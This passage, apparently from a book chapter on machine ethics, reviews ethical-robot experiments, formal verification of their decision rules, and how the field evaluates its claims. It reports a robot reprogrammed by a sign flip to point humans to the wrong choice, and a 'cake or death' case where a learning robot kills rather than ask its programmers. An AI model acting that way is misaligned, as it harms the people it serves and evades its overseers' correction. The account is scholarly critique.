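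A simplified case shows how switching can make the robot fail to save either proxy. Suppose the two proxies are in opposite directions, each four seconds away from the robot, and both will reach the hole in five seconds. The robot can save either, but not both. After travelling towards one for a second, it is three seconds from that proxy with four seconds left, so it should carry on. If it turns back instead, it cannot reach the other proxy in time, because that one is now five seconds away, and after a second of travelling back it can no longer reach the first in time either. Turning back is a mistake, but it is consistent with the way Winfield and colleagues scored actions, which favoured moving towards a proxy in danger, because both proxies are in danger. Each simulation also assumed that the robot would complete its action, although the robot could choose a different one half a second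 later.

A check that the robot always moves towards somebody in danger would miss this fault, because the robot can pass it at every moment and still save nobody. The check would have to cover whole sequences of decisions and test whether the robot arrives in time. Over the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of the 66 proxies. A robot that picked one proxy at the start of each run and stuck with it would presumably have saved at least 33.

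The frequent restarts were useful, however, because real robots never move exactly as a simulator predicts. By starting again from the latest positions, the engine corrected its errors as the robot approached the proxy. The restarts made the second trial reliable but contributed to the failures in the third.

Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between the two proxies, partly because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. The second reason is a good one for not programming the robot to prefer one kind of person to another. It is a weaker reason for leaving out a rule to finish a rescue once begun, since hardly any ethical theory would recommend saving nobody when the robot could save somebody. One reader of the blog replied with a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*,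 in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice.

*How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), which Winfield published on Robohub, includes an assessment of the robot by the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper. She wrote that any plausible moral theory takes some account of consequences, so Winfield could claim that the robot attends to "one kind of moral consideration". This is much weaker than claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield agreed that the robot was not very ethical, and called it an "ethical zombie" because it could neither choose its own rules nor justify its decisions afterwards. He still counted it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme.

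### An ethical layer for humanoid robots

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield next moved the idea to Nao robots, the small humanoids that the Andersons had also used. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) described an "ethical layer" that sits on top of a robot's existing controller. Like Arkin's governor, the layer checks proposed actions before the robot carries them out, but it also predicts what each action will lead to. It can block a bad action or impose a better one.

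The layer represents safety as a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is the predicted final distance in metres from a dangerous spot, then:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the dangerous spot itself, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action would leave the human within about 36 centimetres of the danger, where the safety value is 0.75 or less, that value alone determines the action's score. Otherwise the score depends on whether the robot obeys its orders and on its own safety. This scoring was meant to put Asimov's three laws in their proper order.

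Vanderelst and Winfield tested the order of priority in four experiments, with a second Nao as a proxy for the human. When the ethical robot's default goal was dangerous and nobody else was at risk, it went somewhere safe. When the proxy told it aloud to go to the dangerous place, it obeyed. When the proxy walked towards danger, the robot stepped into its path and stopped it, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the proxy was. In the last experiment, the robot had been told to go elsewhere, but the proxy was walking towards danger. The robot stopped the proxy first and then went where it had been told to go.

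The layer also had a partial remedy for dithering. It imposed an action only if that action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, so that small fluctuations could not keep changing the robot's course. But none of the four experiments put two proxies in danger at once, so they did not show whether the threshold would have prevented the earlier failures.

The conditions were again very favourable. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres, and overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets. The ethical robot could walk at 8 centimetres a second and the proxy at 3, about a fortieth of an adult's walking speed. The proxy turned its head towards its goal, which let the ethical robot infer where it was going, and stopped whenever the ethical robot came within half a metre. The researchers acknowledged that modelling a human well enough might be the hardest part of the design,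 but thought simple models could suffice for robots with limited uses.

Vanderelst and Winfield worded their claim more cautiously in the journal version than in the preprint. The preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), states that the layer "ensures robots behave according to a predetermined set of ethical rules". In the journal version's abstract, they claim only that the layer enables the robot to prevent harm "in simple test scenarios", which is what the experiments support.

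The preprint also suggests that people could write rules that guarantee ethical behaviour for a robot with few actions, limited senses and a restricted job, since it is easier to define a good driver than a good person. A narrow job does make the rules easier to write. But a guarantee for a car would have to cover every situation it can get into, and these vary enormously even though a car has only a few controls.

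### One line of code

In 2014, a BBC radio interviewer asked Winfield whether somebody who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield wrote in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016) that he had known the answer was yes but had not yet realised how easy it would be.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One Nao robot played a human who did not know which button was right, and a second played an assistant that had that information. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. Its predictions assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed, and the researchers had programmed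 the robot playing the human to do so.

The assistant scored each outcome with the same formula as before, except that *d* was now the final distance from the wrong button. *q*(human) is the score for the human's final position, *q*(robot) is the score for the robot's own, and *q* is the total by which the assistant ranks its actions. The researchers changed only the line of code that calculates *q*.

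| Version | Formula | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*(human) | The robot does nothing | The robot points to the right button and the human changes course |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*(robot) | The robot goes to the right button and blocks the human | The robot goes to the right button and lets the human lose |
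| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*(human) | The robot points to the wrong button and the human changes course | The robot does nothing |

The aggressive robot differs from the ethical one by a minus sign in front of *q*(human). Suppose the human is heading for the wrong button. If the robot does nothing, *q*(human) will be about 0.08, and if it points to the correct button, close to 1. The ethical robot therefore ranks pointing higher. With the minus sign, the values become −0.08 and nearly −1, so the aggressive robot ranks doing nothing higher, even though it gains nothing from the human's loss.

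Vanderelst and Winfield called this result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same ability to predict people's behaviour whether it helps or harms them. The result still shows how much a guarantee for the ethical version would depend on nobody changing the program after it was checked.

They then described three ways such a change might happen. A manufacturer could secretly program a robot to exploit its users, much as Volkswagen had cheated in emissions tests. Users or support engineers could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Most seriously, hackers could alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Vanderelst and Winfield recommended fixed ethical rules that users cannot adjust. They had apparently changed their minds, since their 2016 preprint on the ethical layer had listed adaptability, including different settings for different users, among the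 layer's advantages.

Encryption and making the robot confirm its rules with a secure server would help against hackers, but Vanderelst and Winfield doubted that either would stop a determined attacker who could steal the keys. In the 2016 version of the paper, they still advocated ethical robots and concluded that preventing misuse required governance backed by legislation. By 2018, they thought that even with strong governance, the risk of tampering raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into robots whose failure could kill.

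The case for governance is strong, since no property of the original program can constrain someone who is free to rewrite it. The argument that ethical robots are especially dangerous is less convincing. Vanderelst and Winfield held that concentrating a robot's behaviour in a few rules makes it "uniquely vulnerable", because a car without explicit ethics would be much harder to turn into a weapon. An ethical layer may make the attack easier, but even a driverless car without one has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them, and an attacker who could rewrite its software could use those predictions to hit them.

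### Flight recorders for robots

The later work put more emphasis on finding out why a robot acted as it did. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the layer's numerical formula with explicit logical rules, which are easier to read and which the researchers could formally verify. They also added a planner that looks for ways to intervene when every action the controller has suggested would leave the human in danger. In their test case, the planner generates three points at which the robot could intercept the human. If the human is already close to danger, the robot chooses the plan with the shorter walk, because walking robots sometimes fall over.

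Charisi and colleagues also added an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on those in aircraft, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed in 2017. It was meant to store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning so that investigators could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. A log of the engine's choices would have been useful in the 2014 trials because it would have shown the robot switching between the proxies.

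Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for these recorders. They considered it irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one that interacts directly with people) without a recorder. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor and motor data along with the robot's decisions, and overwrites the oldest records when it is full. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This one-way flow conflicts with one proposed use, answering a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read its own recorder. They acknowledged the conflict in a footnote.

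A more serious weakness is that the draft requires records of the robot's actions to include little beyond the time and a checksum for detecting errors. The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, so a manufacturer could comply without recording why the robot did anything. The draft was open for comment, and requiring this field would be a sensible change.

In the editorial of a special issue, *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) linked recorders to a wider demand for transparency. They supported the principle that people should always be able to find out how and why an autonomous system made a decision. The IEEE was then drafting a transparency standard, P7001.

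For machines that reason about ethics, they also proposed a probationary period in which people would review every ethical decision, perhaps with a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society. This resembles the way professions supervise new members, but reviewers would need some way to select decisions, because an engine that chooses an action every half second makes 172,800 choices a day. They could realistically examine only those where the ethical layer had changed the robot's planned action, and would miss cases where the layer should have intervened but did not.

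Winfield's own enthusiasm had faded by then. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), on Robohub, he wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but added, "Now I'm not so sure." The 2019 editorial recommends that all potentially harmful robots and AI systems be designed to avoid unethical outcomes, which would make them implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. It expresses much more hesitation about explicit ethical agents, and doubt that people should build them even if they can.

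In his 2025 account, Winfield still describes the 2014 robot as, to the best of his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. The Andersons had made a similar claim for their Nao in 2010, and the 2017 paper on the ethical layer acknowledges their robot. Winfield also reports that machine ethics is still basic research done by a very small community, and that no ethical robots are in real-world use or likely to be for some years.

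## What did formal verification establish about ethical robots?

Winfield's trials with two proxy humans consisted of 33 runs, but no number of runs could have covered every way the robots might move. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, had used model checking on programs that control aircraft and spacecraft before working with Winfield on the consequence engine. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the three wrote that nobody could be certain the engine took the most ethical option. They set out to verify its decisions and described the work as first steps.

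### A rescue on 25 squares

The team's model checker, AJPF, runs a Java program through all its possible executions. The original engine was in Python, so the team had to write a new one, and the whole prototype took less than a week. The new engine keeps only the actions least bad for humans, and from those, the ones least bad for the robot. The robot then picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. The program that controlled the e-pucks had combined everything into one weighted score, so the team checked something closer to the published description of the engine than to the code used in the trials.

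A model checker of this kind also needs a finite number of states, which a physical arena does not have, so the team replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that has the hole in its central square. The robot and the two humans start in a column along one side, and the robot cannot reach its goal in one move. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. A human next to the hole is in danger.

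The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because a human sometimes does fall in. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and a human in danger, so a robot that went straight towards the human would fall in first.

The team then looked for a weaker property that did hold. They made the grid tell the robot whenever a human was in danger and whenever it had a safe path to that human. These signals did not affect what the robot did, and served only to let the checker refer to them. With □ again for "at every moment" and B(*r*, *p*) for "robot *r* believes *p*", the checker proved for each human *h*:

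□((B(*r*, danger(*h*)) ∧ B(*r*, path(*h*))) → □¬B(*r*, fallen(*h*)))

In words, whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and believes that it has a safe path to them, it never afterwards believes that they have fallen into the hole. (The paper prints the brackets so that the first □ covers only the two conditions. That would make the formula trivially true, since nobody is in danger at the start, and the version here follows the explanation in the text.)

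### Why the second human usually falls

The team also exported the model to PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities. In its results, the first human never falls into the hole and the second falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32), although the theorem holds for both.

The robot's first move explains this result. A human has to take at least one step before the robot can tell they are in danger. By then the robot has moved to a far corner, which is as close to its goal as it can safely get in one move. From there it can reach the first human, but the hole is between it and the second. The robot believes the second human is in danger but does not believe it has a safe path, so the theorem does not apply. Dennis and colleagues noted that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

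An observer would probably say the robot should have stayed where it could reach both humans. The engine cannot determine this because it simulates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues listed this among its limits, noting that it cannot take into account that an action may lead to a situation where every later option is unethical. The failed proof was at least as useful as the successful one because it drew attention to a fault in the robot's behaviour that the theorem about beliefs does not cover.

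The model's figures also differ a good deal from those in the laboratory. On the grid, at least one human always survives and both survive 28% of the time, whereas the e-puck saved at least one proxy in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can get anywhere in a single step. The e-puck's worst failures came from dithering between the proxies, which the model could not reproduce because its robot arrives before it can switch targets.

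On the grid, the simulation gives the robot correct beliefs about the humans, so the theorem can easily be read as a statement about what happens to people. Dennis (2023) summarises it roughly that way in the lecture slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, saying that the human doesn't fall if the robot can always find a safe path when it believes the human is in danger. This is a fair description of the grid. But a physical robot with its camera switched off would also satisfy the original formula, so for physical robots the summary needs the further premise that the robot notices when someone is in danger.

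### Every prediction for four actions

The grid result depends on the layout of one small world, so the team also checked the engine without a world. They gave it four unnamed actions and used the checker to generate the predictions. Any action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible predictions, and the checker explored all 65,536 (16⁴) combinations for the four actions.

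Formal verification proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if all four actions are predicted to do so. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative is predicted to do the same or to lead to a fall or a collision for the human. The engine therefore follows the priorities its designers intended, whatever the simulator's output.

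This is a worthwhile result. The aggressive robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game differed from the ethical one by a single minus sign, and rerunning a check of this kind after the change would have revealed it immediately.

However, the verification covers only one outcome of each type per action. The engine adds up the scores of all the humans an action affects, to minimise the number of people harmed. With the original scores of 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fatal fall, bumping into three people would total 12, so the engine would let one person die instead. That would make the theorem about the hole false. Dennis and colleagues did not claim to have checked such cases, but their example shows how narrow a range "all combinations" can cover.

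The researchers acknowledged other limitations. The engine always puts humans before the robot, so it could not let the robot go slightly too close to someone even to save the robot from destruction. It judges an outcome the same way in all circumstances, which would be too simple for a home robot that has to weigh privacy against reporting a problem. It also relies on the simulator for its predictions and on people to set its priorities.

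### An aircraft with no good options

In 2016, Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published a related study of an uncrewed aircraft. They assumed the aircraft behaves ethically in normal operation, when it follows the rules of the air. Ethical reasoning begins only when something unexpected happens and a planning system has to suggest new courses of action. The agent, the part of the program that makes decisions, then chooses among the plans according to a ranking of ethical principles.

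Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the ranking for an emergency landing. Harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. To compare two plans, the agent sets aside the principles that both would violate and finds the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If those violations are equally serious, the plan that violates more principles is worse.

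The slides by Dennis contain an example with an aircraft at an airport, and the landing ranking can settle it.

| Plan | What it damages or endangers |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft and airport equipment |
| Turn right | The aircraft and people on the ground |
| Continue | People in a crewed aircraft |

Turning left and turning right both damage the aircraft, so the choice between them depends on the other harms. Turning left is better because it harms property, whereas turning right harms people. It is also better than continuing, since endangering people in another aircraft is worse than any damage to equipment. The aircraft therefore turns left, although this is certain to cause damage and continuing might cause none.

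Most people would agree with this choice, but the rule takes no account of how likely a harm is or how many people it affects. A one-in-a-million risk to one person therefore counts for more than the certain loss of the aircraft, and two plans rank equally if they differ only in whether they endanger one person or fifty.

The team gave the agent unnamed plans with every combination of violated principles, to check that it always chose the least unethical. They also varied which sites on a fixed list were available for landing, to check, for example, that the aircraft landed on a public road only if there was no empty field. Finally, they varied whether the plans succeeded. They proved that the agent never executes a plan that it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and that it then chooses the least unethical one.

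The theorem depends on what the agent "knows". Charisi and colleagues explain that the agent relies on an external system to identify which principles each plan would violate. Suppose that system reports that a field is empty when someone is asleep in the long grass, and the aircraft lands there and kills them. The theorem still holds, because the agent chose the plan that violated no principle according to its information.

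The researchers said they wanted this kind of result. Fisher (2015) told a workshop that by checking the agent they verify "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", rather than what the system does. They had good reason to choose this, since nobody can list everything that might happen to an aircraft. As a result, though, the theorems never require the aircraft to look for the sleeper. Dennis's slides list "situational awareness", or getting the information needed to begin ethical reasoning, among the open questions.

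### Two walking robots and 1.7 million states

The grid study had checked a rewritten program, and the aircraft was hypothetical. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues tried to verify the ethical reasoning of a robot that they also tested in the laboratory. They wrote the ethical rules in a restricted style of Python that software could translate automatically into a model for the checker. They still checked a model rather than the Python program itself, and they recommended building a checker for Python.

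The rules apply Asimov's three laws in order. The robot compares tasks first by how close each would leave the human to danger, then by whether each follows orders, and last by the robot's own safety. The checker had to prove one property for each law. For the third law, the property is that the robot chooses a task that puts it in more danger than another only if the other task would leave the human much closer to danger or take the robot much further from where it was told to go.

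| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| Time to prove each property | 43 to 52 seconds | 64 to 76 hours |
| Extra assumptions | None | The comparisons are consistent |

The team stopped the first attempt with three tasks after a week, before it had finished. The checker was spending time on impossible situations, such as one in which task A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. There is then no best task, and the robot selects nothing. The team therefore added the assumption that such cycles never occur, which is reasonable because distances in a real room cannot be ordered in a cycle. This reduced the search enough to complete the proof. The researchers also suggested running a monitor on a working robot to detect when an assumption in the proof does not hold.

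But adding one task increased the checking time from under a minute to about three days, which suggests that verifying a robot with dozens of options would be difficult. Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks sufficient because their planner adds three when a human is in danger. In the trials, however, the robot compared five, since its two original destinations stayed on the list. Because the robot compares any two tasks in the same way, the result very likely extends to five, although the checker did not verify this.

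The paper describes the robot as "believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot", and a footnote adds that this was in a simple laboratory test scenario. It also says that the researchers verified that the system obeys Asimov's laws, which is more than they proved. The checker takes the results of the comparisons as given. It does not examine the distance at which the robot starts to count a human as endangered (1.5 metres in most of the trials and 1 metre in the last), so a badly chosen distance would pass every check. The paper is more accurate when it says that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", but that it is possible to show that the agent acts for the right reasons.

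The physical trials tested some of what the proof left out. The robot misjudged how long it would take to walk to the meeting point, and it approached the proxy from the side instead of stepping into its path. It still stopped the proxy because it recalculated about once a second. When the researchers added a rule favouring early arrival, the robot reached the path in time. Checking the decision rules could not have revealed the timing error, because it concerned the robot's walking.

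Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls such a mismatch between model and world the "reality gap" and says the environment is arguably the biggest external challenge for verification. Crude models can still be very useful, and Luckcuck cites a robot study in which a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a field test. The grid did worse for the e-puck, probably because its designers simplified the timing of the robot's movements, and the rescue depended on that timing.

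### Can a proof show that a program works?

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such proofs long before anyone applied them to ethics. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process, in which colleagues read it, discuss it and use it in their own work. The three doubted that proofs about programs could earn the same trust, because such proofs are long and tedious and hardly anybody reads them. In 1988, James Fetzer argued that proof alone cannot show how a machine will behave, because a proof can establish something about an algorithm, which is abstract, but a running program is a physical process.

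The Liverpool papers cite both works as general references on verification and don't discuss their arguments. The first objection seems to apply to these papers, since nobody will read 1.7 million states. But the group published its code, so anyone who doubts a result can rerun the check. A failed check also produces a counterexample that a person can read. People still have to trust the checker and read the properties it proved. Those are only a few lines long, but the misplaced brackets in the grid theorem suggest that they still need careful reading.

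Fetzer's objection is harder to dismiss for robots, and the group's theorems are largely compatible with it. They cover what an agent chooses given its beliefs, not whether its sensors or motors work. They do still assume that the computer running the agent works properly.

Selmer Bringsjord, whose own method depends on proofs about robots, defended program verification in 2015 by arguing that Fetzer's position refutes itself. Fetzer supports his position with an argument, and any person or machine that checks an argument is also a physical thing that can go wrong. If this unreliability undermined proofs about programs, it would undermine Fetzer's argument too.

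Bringsjord's reply answers the objection that proofs about programs are worthless because machines are fallible. But even a trustworthy proof about what a robot will choose does not establish what will result from that choice, so for ethical robots, what a proof is about matters more than the dispute over whether it can be trusted. Someone can be completely certain that the aircraft's agent prefers an empty field and still not know whether the field is empty.

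### The house that would not evacuate

A ranking that suits one situation may be wrong in another, and the early systems could not distinguish between the two. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues addressed this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021) by letting a program switch between sets of values as its situation changes. Their example is a smart home that can turn on the lights, start a games console or try to evacuate the residents. Being able to see is valuable in the evening when people are awake, but has no value when they are asleep. Leaving the house normally carries a small penalty, which drops to zero in a fire.

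The team tried two ethical theories. The utilitarian version adds up the value of the consequences. It starts the games console if noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television. The Kantian version does not, because that would use the children purely as a means to somebody else's end. It does start the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, since the children benefit from those. The Kantian rule can only forbid actions, so on a quiet evening it would allow evacuating the house as well as turning on the lights. The team therefore let the utilitarian program choose among the actions that the rule allowed.

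For both versions the checker proved a safety property, where ◇ means "at some time from now on" and D means that the agent attempts an action:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

One sensible property to check is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. If residents can change the settings, an innocent change to the screen-time rules might interfere with the response to a fire, and the checker can show them the situation in which this happens. But the property can hold even if a flat battery in the smoke detector keeps the agent from believing there is a fire, a locked door blocks the evacuation, or the attempt comes too late. Dennis and colleagues said they did not believe their work fully solved the problem of guaranteeing ethical behaviour, and warned that people might think it did.

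The group had more trouble with a third theory it gave the house, the doctrine of double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested on trolley problems. The researchers could not agree on what to do about the result and left it out of the 2021 paper. Dennis and Fisher described it in 2024. In a simplified version, having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and having everyone safe scores +10. There is a fire at night, and the house has four options.

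| Action | Result | Total | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everyone stays in the burning house | 0 | No |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but nobody tells them to leave | −1 | No |
| Attempt to evacuate | Nobody can see the way out | 0 | No |
| Do both | Everyone leaves safely | +9 | No |

The last option has by far the best total. But people can leave only because the lights let them see. The lights count as bad, so the house would be using a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine forbids. Since no action is permitted, the program defaults to doing nothing.

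Dennis and Fisher used this case to challenge the common idea in machine ethics that a system is correct by construction, and needs no further checking, if the people it affects can read and approve its values. Here the values look harmless, and many people would have approved them without noticing that the house would let its residents burn to save electricity. The program's reasoning was also correct in the sense that it applied the doctrine exactly as written. Only a test against a particular scenario, a fire at night, exposed the problem.

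They were inclined to solve it by treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that the lights would be neutral and the wasted electricity a side effect. This removes the objection, but it shows how much depends on how a programmer divides up events. By the same method, one could say that a person pushed in front of a trolley stops it with their body, which is neutral, and that their death is a side effect. The simplified model as printed has another fault. The doctrine requires the agent to intend something good, but the model does not list anybody's safety among the intended results, so the house would not evacuate in daylight either.

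Dennis and Fisher concluded that researchers need to check two kinds of property. The first kind shows that a program applies its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always picks the least bad option according to that theory. The proofs about the four actions and about Asimov's laws are of this kind. The second kind tests whether people chose the right rules, by checking what the program does in situations where they already know the right answer. This is closer to validation, and a model checker can help by trying many variations of a scenario, but people still have to think of the scenarios, such as the fire.

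### Reliable autonomous systems in 2026

Dennis and Fisher took part in a June 2024 workshop in the Netherlands for specialists in formal methods and robotics. In the report that followed, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write that the problem of assuring autonomous systems "remains unresolved". The difficulties they list include modelling an unpredictable physical environment and dealing with components whose workings nobody can inspect. They also write that explicit rules are usually easier to verify than machine learning, which copes better with large problems. All the programs in this section use explicit rules.

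Most of the report's 11 case studies concern safety in a particular job, such as inspecting mines or following underwater pipes. However, one project on driverless cars includes "moral traffic agents", which are meant to resolve conflicts involving ambiguous traffic rules and competing goals.

Another paper, on a robot arm that grasps space debris, shows how engineers now combine methods. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, proved what they could about the software before it ran, and used monitors to check the system while it was running. They tested the system in simulation and on a physical rig. The monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced, and the rig exposed hardware limitations in cases where the requirements had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

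## How did the field evaluate its own claims?

Many builders of ethical machines checked their work far less thoroughly than the Liverpool group did. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) report that over half of the papers they surveyed offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. In another survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Nallur calls the objective validation of such machines an unresolved problem.

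### Forty-nine papers

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for the word "implementation" combined with terms such as "machine ethics" and "roboethics". Of about 700 results, they kept the 37 papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and described a system in enough detail for somebody to build it, which excluded purely theoretical work. They then followed up related work and the first authors' other papers until they found nothing new that met these criteria, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. They sent a draft to 45 of the papers' authors, and the 18 replies led to changes in the entries for four papers.

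The survey states that the papers with a proper evaluation split about evenly between tests and proofs. The entries in its classification table lean more towards tests:

| Evaluation | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 15 | MedEthEx, GenEth, Winfield's e-pucks, the Parkinson's robot |
| Proof | 9 | The double-effect program, the consequence engine on the grid, the uncrewed aircraft |
| Test and proof | 1 | A system for driverless cars that draws on public opinion |
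| Informal | 14 | Arkin's military governor |
| None | 11 | JEREMY |

The table has 50 entries because it lists two programs from one paper separately. Exactly half of the entries have an informal evaluation or none.

Eight of the nine programs with proofs reason with logic or explicit rules, which a theorem prover or model checker can analyse. The builders tested two of the three systems based on neural networks and did not evaluate the third. Builders seem to have chosen how to evaluate a system more by its technique than by what could go wrong. Only one entry combines a proof with a test, although each method can find faults that the other misses.

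Only about a quarter of the systems used a robot, real or simulated, and 27% processed their inputs automatically. For the rest, somebody had to prepare the inputs by hand, which often means deciding which facts are morally relevant. Such an evaluation cannot show whether the system would have identified those facts itself. Only about six systems had complete links to published code.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, shared sets of tasks that let researchers compare systems. They thought the field was split into clusters of scholars who confirmed each other's assumptions and communicated little with other clusters. For example, one cluster translated ethical theories into logic and another used machine learning. Without a common test, nobody could say whether a governor like Arkin's or an engine like Winfield's would protect more people in the same situation.

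### Where the right answers come from

A benchmark needs correct answers, and Tolmeijer and colleagues saw a problem with every source of them.

Public opinion varies between cultures, and a single country may be evenly divided on a question such as abortion. Agreement doesn't settle the matter either, since there was once broad agreement that slavery was acceptable. Ethicists also disagree deeply with one another, and some researchers question whether they have any special expertise in moral judgement. The law offers clearer answers but is silent on most of everyday morality. It is rarely illegal to lie, yet people would be outraged by a care robot that lied to them constantly. (The survey's table classes the e-puck and Nao experiments as tests against "laws", presumably meaning Asimov's.)

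With a proof, researchers don't need to label individual cases, but they must assume that a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. Example scenarios give a first indication of what a machine can do but leave most situations untested. Some papers reported only that their results were reasonable, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found that it was often unclear what this meant.

According to the survey, these problems should not stop anyone from building a benchmark. Runaway trolleys are extremely rare, and in many areas of life ordinary people and experts largely agree about how to behave. The survey therefore recommends a separate benchmark for each domain, made up of typical cases with answers that the domain's experts accept. The proposal is practical, but agreement may be harder to find than it suggests. GenEth's ethicists disagreed most about a fairly ordinary case, in which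 a patient refuses treatment.

### Trolleys, cakes and burning rooms

In the absence of benchmarks, engineers mostly used moral dilemmas. Nallur lists four common ones:

- The trolley problem, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used for their double-effect program, is the most popular.
- In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk destruction to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it.
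- In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot finds that lying and guilt would get its patient to exercise.
- In "cake or death", a robot that is still learning its values must choose between baking a cake and killing someone.

The last of these is useful because everyone knows the right answer, so it can reveal a fault in the way a machine learns. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot gives equal weight to two theories. On one theory baking is good and worth 1 point, and on the other killing is good and worth 3. Averaged over the two theories, baking scores 0.5 and killing 1.5. The robot could ask its programmers which theory is right, but it predicts that they will say baking, after which it could score only 1. A badly designed robot therefore kills without asking, because 1.5 is more than 1.

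Resolving the trolley problem can't show that a machine behaves ethically, because people disagree about the answer. Nallur explains that builders commonly count an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way, but when the dilemma is contested, this shows only that the program does what they intended. Nallur acknowledges that critics may find these dilemmas too narrow or think they reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. Using more dilemmas from more domains would help with the narrowness. Nallur still expected engineers to keep using dilemmas until somebody offered another objective test.

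Trials with people were less common. Of the ten implementations Nallur compared, three had user studies, five had simulations and four had neither. Six had published code, a much higher proportion than in the larger survey, though Nallur did not choose the ten as a representative sample.

### The case against moral Turing tests

Another approach is to compare a machine with people. Colin Allen and others proposed the original moral Turing test in 2000. In it, a judge discusses morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. GenEth's test was a variant that measured how often its answers agreed with those of ethicists.

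In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that the test is based on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by giving plausible answers that rest on poor reasoning. The test might also accept human standards from a machine that could do better. They prefer verification, by which they mean designing a system that represents its norms explicitly and reasons from them openly, so that people can predict how it will behave. Scheutz was then leading the US Navy's project to build robots of roughly this kind.

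Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, agree with the criticism and add that the test measures conversation, whereas morality is mainly about what someone does. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* nevertheless develops such a test, while reporting another part of Arnold and Scheutz's argument, that morality requires autonomy, which a test of imitation cannot establish. This objection matters if the test is meant to show that a machine is a moral agent. A hospital that wants to buy a robot has the simpler question of whether it makes good decisions, and a blind comparison of its decisions with those of good nurses would be useful evidence.

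Verification in Arnold and Scheutz's sense also needs tests. The smart home that would not evacuate its residents correctly followed its explicit rules. Its designers found the problem by asking what it would do in a fire at night, which is the kind of question a judge might ask in a moral Turing test.

### Nobody repeated the robot experiments

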